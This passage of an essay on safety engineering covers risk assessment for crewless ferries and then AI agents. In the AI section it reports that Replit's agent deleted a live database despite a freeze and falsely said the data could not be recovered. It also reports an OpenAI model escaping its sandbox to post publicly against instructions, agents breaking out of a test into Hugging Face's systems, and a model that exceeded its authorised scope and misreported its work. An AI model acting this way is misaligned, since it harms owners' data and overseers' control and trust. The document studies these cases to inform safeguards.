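Suppose the ferry loses electrical power and starts to drift. Under RBAT's rules, the analyst assumes that a hazard such as a rocky shore is close enough to matter and that no mitigation works. The worst outcome is then a grounding with hundreds of people on board, which would be near the top of any severity scale. EMSA's description of the ferry includes five possible mitigations. The right-hand column is an illustrative judgement of when each one would deserve no credit:

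| Mitigation | When it should not count |
|---|---|
| The second switchboard keeps supplying power | The fault spreads through the connection between the switchboards |
| The control system restarts the power | The control system caused the blackout |
| The engineer on land intervenes | The control system, which relays the engineer's commands, has failed |
| The ferry drops its anchor | The water is too deep |
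| A tug takes the ferry in tow | The tug can't arrive in time |

The automatic restart and the engineer both depend on the same control system, so a careful analyst would treat them as one layer unless the engineer had another way to reach the machinery. The anchor is independent of both, but it would help only in shallow water near the shore. The fjord is up to about 600 metres deep, far deeper than a ferry's anchor chain would normally reach. If the wind pushes the ferry towards rocks 600 metres away at 1 metre per second, a tug has ten minutes to arrive.

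A chief engineer on board could reset a breaker by hand or replace a blocked fuel filter. Neither job is on the list of mitigations because the ferry's design has no way to do it remotely. An analyst who starts from the list could easily miss that these repairs are no longer possible. A safer method would be to list everything the engineer on a crewed ferry does in a blackout, then ask what happens to each task without a crew.

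### The case against leaving out probability

RBAT's main weakness is that its risk ratings don't account for how often the mitigations are needed. As with the pond robot's whiskers, the number of accidents depends on this as well as on how often the mitigations fail. A ferry with ten blackouts a year will have about 100 times as many accidents as one with equally good mitigations and a blackout every ten years, but RBAT would give both the same risk rating.

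EMSA wants RBAT to show whether automation is at least as safe as conventional shipping. Taking the engineer off a ship makes recovery harder, and the owner might compensate by buying more reliable machinery. An assessment that leaves out how often the machinery fails can't show whether its reliability makes up for the engineer's absence. DNV reasonably objects to estimating software failures, but that is a weak reason to ignore the failure data on pumps and generators.

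Rating a mitigation's effectiveness still involves a judgement about probability, expressed in words, because "effective" means that the mitigation will usually work. DNV also calibrated its limits for acceptable risk against those in other safety standards.

DNV's choice is still defensible because a company can make almost any design look safe by claiming that the initial failure is extremely rare, and fuel depot analyses often used failure rates without evidence. Under RBAT, the company has to show what happens if the failure does occur. The best compromise is probably to keep RBAT's rating as a minimum standard for mitigations and add failure rates wherever records support them. For software, analysts could test whether the conclusion changes when they assume a rate ten or a hundred times higher.

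RBAT also has no obvious place for a measure that only makes an accident less severe. Its severity rating assumes that no mitigation works, and its mitigations are measures that prevent the accident. A fire crew that saves half the ship would therefore not count in either. An analyst using RBAT could overlook much of what a crew does to reduce the consequences of an accident. The European method for drones, by contrast, explicitly credits measures that soften a crash.

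### Safety-II and the crew's improvisation

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, contrasts Safety-I, the traditional approach of finding out what goes wrong and preventing it, with Safety-II, which also involves studying why things usually go right. He argues that they go right because people constantly adjust what they do, since no procedure fits every situation. On this view, removing people because they make mistakes also removes a source of safety that accident statistics do not measure.

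Eriksen's work gives this view some support. People discovered 87% of the near misses he studied. He also found that the usual method for planning maintenance obscures the crew's contribution because it assumes someone will make repairs. The method had to be changed before it could be used to identify what would be lost on a ship without a crew.

Improvisation also causes accidents. The supervisors at Buncefield kept a faulty gauge in use by freeing it whenever it stuck, which helped delay a proper repair. In 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm. According to Eriksen, three seemingly separate generators lost oil pressure because of bad weather and improper operating practices. The crew restarted the engines just in time to keep the ship from running aground.

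People discovered 87% of the near misses and caused 38%, but these figures can't show whether crews do more good than harm, because near-miss reports leave out the cases where the crew failed and an accident followed. Accident reports leave out the cases where the crew succeeded, so the figure Eriksen quotes, that 65.8% of accidents in 2018 involved human action, doesn't show how many accidents people prevented. To find out whether removing the crew makes a ship safer, researchers would need to count the crew's failures and successes on the same ships.

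I think Safety-II is right that a safety case has to list the work crews do to keep a ship safe, even if crews turn out to cause more accidents than they prevent, because a company can't replace work it has never listed. The replacement doesn't have to imitate what the crew did, though. For example, installing a machine that never leaks is better than using a robot that is good at noticing leaks.

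### Testing a replacement for unwritten work

A company could start by testing its automation with the crew still on board. The automatic systems and the control centre would run the ship, and the crew would record every fault they noticed. The crew would step in only if the control centre did not react within an agreed time, or sooner if there was immediate danger. Each intervention would reveal a task the new system could not yet do.

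This would take less time than waiting for accidents. The system would have to handle 59 serious faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that it handles at least 95% of them. At the rate in Eriksen's reports, 28 ships would produce that many in about seven months. Showing that it handles at least 99% would take 299 in a row, the same number as for the drone parachutes, and nearly three years. The company would have to start counting again after any major change to the software.

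The test would probably miss some of the crew's work. An engineer who tightens a loose fitting on the way to lunch may not think it worth recording, so observers should sail with the crew and ask about such jobs. The crew might also become less attentive if the automation worked well, as the operator of Uber's test car did.

The company could also create faults on purpose, for example by letting a little water into the engine room or disconnecting a sensor. This works well for known problems but can't test for faults that nobody has imagined. Long voyages with the crew forbidden to make routine repairs would be a good addition, because they would show whether the ship can reach port with several things broken at once.

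Better sensors would help with detection, but some failures give no measurable warning. Eriksen also points out that many methods of checking machinery need a person to use a handheld instrument or take part of the machine apart. Even if operators in a control centre detect every fault in time, they may have no way to fix it.

### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, planned to adopt a code for autonomous ships in 2026. The code is voluntary at first, so it binds a shipowner only if the country where the ship is registered requires it. It calls for assessing the risks of operating the ship autonomously. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session*, a draft proposal for an IMO meeting in 2023, presented RBAT as a suitable method and arranged it so it could fit into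 section 2.4 of the code.

By 2023, an IMO working group had agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, however advanced its automation. The master may work on land but must have the means to intervene. This makes clear who is responsible for the ship and rules out a design that nobody can override.

A master on land can order a change of course, start a standby pump or call a tug, but can't do the crew's practical work, such as repairing the pump that failed. If the risk assessment takes credit for the master's response to emergencies, it should list the ones the master can deal with from land and describe what the ship will do about the others until someone can get on board.

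## AI agents: written rules followed by a machine

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as edit a file, query a database or send a message. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives. People who set up an agent often write down safety rules for it, such as "Do not change the live database", as they would for a new employee.

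A written rule in an AI agent's instructions is still a procedure, with a machine following it instead of a person, and it has a *c* and an *e* like any other. It works only if the model interprets it correctly, applies it to the case at hand and gives it priority over its other instructions, every time. An engineered safeguard, such as the pond robot's whiskers, works the same way however the robot's software interprets the situation. A written rule can look like such a safeguard because an agent usually responds to it as the author intended, whereas a ship that has lost its crew has nobody to follow its procedures.

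### Prompts, training and permissions

Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from deleting customer records. The easiest way is to write the rule in the prompt, the text the model receives along with its task. This takes a minute, but the rule then sits among thousands of other words, some of which may conflict with it.

The model's developer can also train the rule into the model, so that it tends to refuse such requests even when nobody mentions the rule. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of refusal from one triggered by a classifier, a separate program that detects harmful requests. The user may see the same refusal in both cases, but a classifier can block a request that the model would have accepted.

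Finally, the company can add an engineered safeguard by withholding permission to delete records. If the agent's account lacks that permission, the database rejects any delete command the agent sends.

The trained rule is the hardest to classify. It is part of the machine, like a design change, which ranks near the top of the military order of precedence, but it resembles staff training more than a relay. Nobody can identify the part of the model that implements the rule or calculate how often that part will fail, and more training can remove the rule. The only way to estimate its reliability is to test it many times. Anderson and Dennis declined to base a safety claim on the pond robot's machine learning for much the same reason.

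The choice also affects which arguments can be used in a safety case. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) discusses four arguments that other researchers have proposed for powerful models: the model cannot cause the harm, outside controls prevent it, the model is trustworthy, or a credible AI adviser judges it safe. A missing permission supports the argument from control, while a rule in a prompt or in training can support only the argument from trustworthiness, which needs evidence about how the model behaves in untested situations.

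### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The freeze existed only as written instructions. According to SaaStr's own account, these included eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit's system offered no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The agent was therefore able to make changes that the instructions prohibited.

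The eleven warnings deserved about as much credit as one, because the same model had to act on all of them, and whatever caused it to disregard one could cause it to disregard the rest. A fuel depot likewise deserves credit for only one layer of protection when the same operator answers two alarms. If the warnings had been independent barriers that each worked 90% of the time, all eleven would have failed together once in 100 billion occasions.

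In its replies to Lemkin, the agent attributed the deletion to panic after its queries returned no results. This is poor evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and that its false statement nearly prevented the recovery. A backup reduces the consequences of a deletion only if someone knows it exists and uses it.

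The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had begun separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". He also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. With the loss of live data as the accident, the measures before and after the incident fall into these classes:

| Measure | Class | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
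| Written freeze | Likelihood | The model follows it |
| Planning-only mode | Elimination, while it is on | Someone selects it |
| No permission to change the live database | Elimination of the direct route | Replit's software |
| Approval of database changes before publishing | Likelihood | The user notices a harmful change |
| Backup and restore | Consequence | Someone knows about the backup and uses it |

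The separation removed the direct route with little loss. Keeping a robot out of a fuel pond means giving up the survey, but a database is easy to copy. The agent can experiment on the development version and, for most apps, consult an up-to-date, read-only copy of the live data. Elimination may be much more common for software agents than for physical machines, because they can often do the whole job on a copy.

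The agent can still affect live data indirectly. According to Replit's documentation, when a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. If the agent has removed a column during development, publishing can remove it from the live data too. Replit flags changes that could lose data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. If the user renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in it is lost. This part of the protection still depends on the user following a procedure.

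Some older apps also took much longer to separate. Under the previous system, a copy of an app used the original's database. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident.

### What the common measures reduce

Most agents don't need protection from exactly this accident, but their owners choose from a fairly standard set of measures. Here the accident is any unauthorised action that costs the owner money, data or secrets:

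| Measure | Class | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool or permission | Elimination of harms that need it | The surrounding software |
| Refusal training | Likelihood | The model |
| Classifier that blocks requests | Likelihood | Another program |
| Approval before an action | Likelihood | A person |
| Spending limit | Consequence | The payment system |
| Backup | Consequence | The backup system and whoever restores the data |

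A spending limit shows how a device and a procedure combine. If an agent can spend at most $200 a day and someone checks the account every week, a faulty agent can waste at most $1,400 before anyone notices. If nobody checks, the limit slows the loss but doesn't cap the total.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind plans to protect powerful models from people who want to misuse them. They list four deployment mitigations:

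- training the model to refuse harmful requests;
- removing the dangerous capability from the model;
- monitoring for attempts to misuse it;
- restricting access to approved users and purposes.

Removing the capability would count as elimination, but Shah and colleagues say this has so far been technically hard to achieve and might also damage useful abilities. The other three measures on the list mainly reduce likelihood, which fits the observation that likelihood measures are the most numerous, although the list is short and covers only misuse.

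A separate group of measures would help society withstand an attack, for example by using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly. As in the bow-ties for ships and drones, how these measures are classified depends on the choice of central event. They reduce consequences if that event is an attacker gaining the dangerous capability, but they reduce likelihood if it is the severe harm itself.

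Shah and colleagues distinguish an AI that causes harm by mistake from one that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work well for mistakes, and suggest using more capable models, deploying in stages, checking the agent's actions and keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes. For the second kind of AI, they would add controls that treat it as an untrusted insider. Nobody has shown whether Replit's agent lost track of the freeze or registered it and deleted the data anyway, so it is hard to say which description fits. Denying the agent permission to delete data would have protected the database in either case.

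Measures of the same type can remove different amounts of risk in different settings. McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" for AI developers' work on a model's general abilities and "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which examines a system where people will use it. An upstream test might show that a model obeys instructions 99% of the time. Failures in the other 1% are a nuisance if the agent works on a disposable copy of a hospital's records but a disaster if it controls the only copy.

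McDermid and colleagues want the two kinds of work to inform each other. Upstream testing would supply a list of ways models go wrong, such as finding a loophole in the goal they were given. Downstream engineers would then ask what each one could do in their own system, much as a HAZOP team asks what would happen if the flow in a pipe stopped. They would combine controls rather than rely on any single one. This is a research proposal, and McDermid and colleagues concede that doing the analysis by hand would be impossible at the scale and speed of modern AI. Still, it would have helped at Replit, where engineers who asked "what if the agent runs a destructive command?" would soon have noticed the risk to the shared database.

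Bowen and colleagues recommend something more immediately practical, testing a model both with and without its safety measures. In the notation used for the hospital robot, the test without them shows the risk when *c* is zero. The test with them shows the risk at the level of compliance the testers managed to provoke, which an attacker may find a way to lower. Weak safety measures are tolerable if the model is harmless without them, but when a dangerous model refuses every test request, its safety depends entirely on those refusals. Bowen and colleagues reviewed the main developers in early 2025 and found that they rarely reported both results.

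### A model that kept trying

Withholding a permission protects a database only if the software enforces the restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave employees limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The challenge's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed those instructions and posted its results publicly.

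Besides the rule in its prompt, the model was constrained by a sandbox, a restricted environment that should have blocked access to outside services. After about an hour, it found a weakness and got through. Earlier models had failed to find one and given up on posting to GitHub. The sandbox had stopped them, but anyone who looked only at the results would have concluded that they obeyed the rule, just as ticks on a surgical checklist can suggest compliance that did not happen.

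The calculations for fuel depots assume that a device breaks at random while it sits idle. A persistent agent can cause a barrier to fail by searching for a way past it. Suppose each independent attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. A model that gives up after ten attempts gets through 1% of the time, while one that makes 1,000 attempts gets through the same barrier 63% of the time. An owner who tested the barrier with last year's model can't assume that it will hold against a more persistent one.

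OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The harm was slight, and the other participants benefited. But nothing can undo a disclosure the way a backup can restore deleted data. If the model had posted a customer's medical history, closing the page would have reduced the consequences only if nobody had read it yet.

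After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the model continue if it was a false alarm, so the final decision again relies on a procedure.

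OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. After several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious circumvention. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give a catch rate or say how many tasks the model carried out in those weeks, so outsiders can't calculate how much the monitor reduces risk.

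In a more serious containment failure in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has its strongest models continuously attack the barriers to find weaknesses. It still uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert.

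Cutting an agent's internet connection is closer to eliminating the hazard than giving it a rule about which websites to visit, and tests can reveal gaps before they cause an accident, but neither makes the agent's permissions perfect. A company that claims a failure rate for a barrier should report which model was used to attack it and for how long.

### How reliably agents follow a policy

Researchers can measure *c* far more easily for an agent than for a ship's engineer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a test called tau-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent receives a written policy, such as the conditions for a refund, and tools for changing orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer. After the conversation, the test compares the database with the one a correct response would have produced.

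Yao and colleagues also measured how consistently an agent handles the same task, using pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In 2024 the best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and they completed fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks in all eight attempts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores don't show how well current agents perform. A successor, tau²-bench (2025), added telephone support tasks in which the simulated customer must also act, such as by changing a setting on their phone.

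An average of 90% can describe two quite different agents. One might have a 90% chance on every task. The other might always succeed on 90% of tasks and always fail on the rest:

| | 90% chance on every task | Always fails on one task in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds on eight attempts out of eight | 43% | 90% |
| Two copies both get the task wrong | 1% | 10% |

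The agent with the worse score over eight attempts benefits from having a second copy check its work. The other agent looks more consistent but doesn't benefit, because its copy would make the same mistakes. Real agents probably fall between the two. pass^k is therefore most useful for finding out what kind of failures an agent has, before deciding whether to add a checker or correct the tasks it gets wrong.

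These scores measure rule-following imperfectly. An agent can fail because it misunderstood the customer, and it can break a rule about what to say without leaving a trace in the database. The simulated customers are mostly trying to get ordinary things done, so a good score doesn't show how the agent would respond to someone trying to trick it.

A failure rate of 10% equals the human error probability of 0.1 that the fuel companies claimed for an operator answering an alarm. But the operator answers an alarm a few times a year, while an agent may handle thousands of requests a day. At one error per 1,000 customers, a clerk who serves 50 customers a day makes a mistake about once every 20 working days, while an agent that serves 5,000 makes five mistakes a day. An agent may therefore need a much lower error rate than the person it replaces, unless its mistakes are easier to reverse.

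The second difference is that one model may do the work of hundreds of people. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models trained on the same data will probably share limitations. They are especially sceptical of safety arguments that rely on one AI's assessment of another. If two clerks each have an error rate of 0.1 and err independently, the chance that both get a case wrong is 0.01. If the clerks are replaced by two copies of one model with the same error rate, the formula for high dependence between people gives 0.1 × (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.055, and for some mistakes the true figure could be close to 0.1.

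### Whether newer models will follow rules better than people

A reasonable reply to all this is that models, unlike people, are improving. An agent doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift, and its owner can give it the whole policy for every task. The owner can also test it on 3,000 cases without waiting years for real ones. If the agent passes them all, and the test resembles its work, the owner can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. A written rule for that agent then deserves more credit than most rules for people. OpenAI trained a model to remember instructions for longer, which suggests that developers can raise *c* deliberately.

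However, newer models do not always improve. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes problems with "scope authorization", in which the model continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

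The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain describes how hard it is to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent trying to finish a job may treat a refused permission as an obstacle like a broken link, so training it to get past broken links could make it worse at respecting refusals.

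OpenAI has not published the rates behind these findings, so GPT-6.1 Astra may still have followed rules more often than many people do. OpenAI's tests also caught the problem before the public release. But the findings show that a new version of a model can be more capable and yet less likely to follow rules. Credit for following rules should therefore apply to a specific version, and a company that switches to a newer one should repeat the tests before it claims the same *c*.

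### People set the permissions

Another reply, which is true and well supported, is that permissions only move the problem, because people configure them. Replit's agent could delete live data because of how people had designed the platform. One of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, as Digital Trends reports, and OpenAI stopped the affected training run.

Approval steps depend on people even more directly. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A dangerous request arrives about every ten days, and someone who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. A high approval rate therefore can't show whether the approver is careful or has stopped paying attention. The operator of Uber's test car also had to watch for a rare failure during a long, uneventful job. A better test would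 be to insert a few harmless requests that the approver should refuse, and count how many are approved.

Asking for fewer approvals should help. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three levels of oversight for agents that write code in banks and other regulated industries. For the most sensitive work, such as changing the rules for approving loans, a person approves both the plan and the release. For less critical work that still affects customers, the agent writes and tests the code, and a person approves only the release. Work on internal tools proceeds automatically and is monitored afterwards. Kang estimates, from a model of the process rather than a trial, that this preserves between 84% and 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents.

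Kang recognises that reviewers may tire, and suggests recording how long they spend on each review and how often they change anything. The larger weakness is that the system can choose the right level of oversight only if someone has described the task correctly. Kang acknowledges that a confidently wrong description can leave a task with too little oversight.

The rules for choosing a level can also be wrong. Kang intends uncertain cases to go to the strictest level, but the published algorithm checks for direct effects on customers before it checks for uncertainty. A task that it records as customer-facing gets the middle level even if the rest of the description is doubtful. The algorithm can also allow an irreversible change to a purely internal system without human approval. Deleting the only copy of a company's internal records could be one such change.

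Kang would allow lighter oversight for a type of task once it has had at least 20 releases in a row without a problem and met other conditions. By the calculation used for drone parachutes, 20 successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. That limit may be low enough for a test tool, but not for a system that could lose customers' money.

An enforced permission still differs from a written rule in when the decision is made. A person sets a permission once, before the agent starts work, and others can inspect it, whereas a model has to apply a written rule correctly every time, often in circumstances the author did not foresee. The cut-off switch at Buncefield differed from an operator answering an alarm in the same way, and its failure shows that safeguards set in advance still need to be checked.

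Before giving an agent access to a live database, the owner can log in with the agent's account, try to delete a dummy record and see whether the database refuses. The owner should repeat the test whenever someone changes the agent's access. The test takes a few minutes, and unlike a test of a written rule, its result doesn't depend on which model will use the account.
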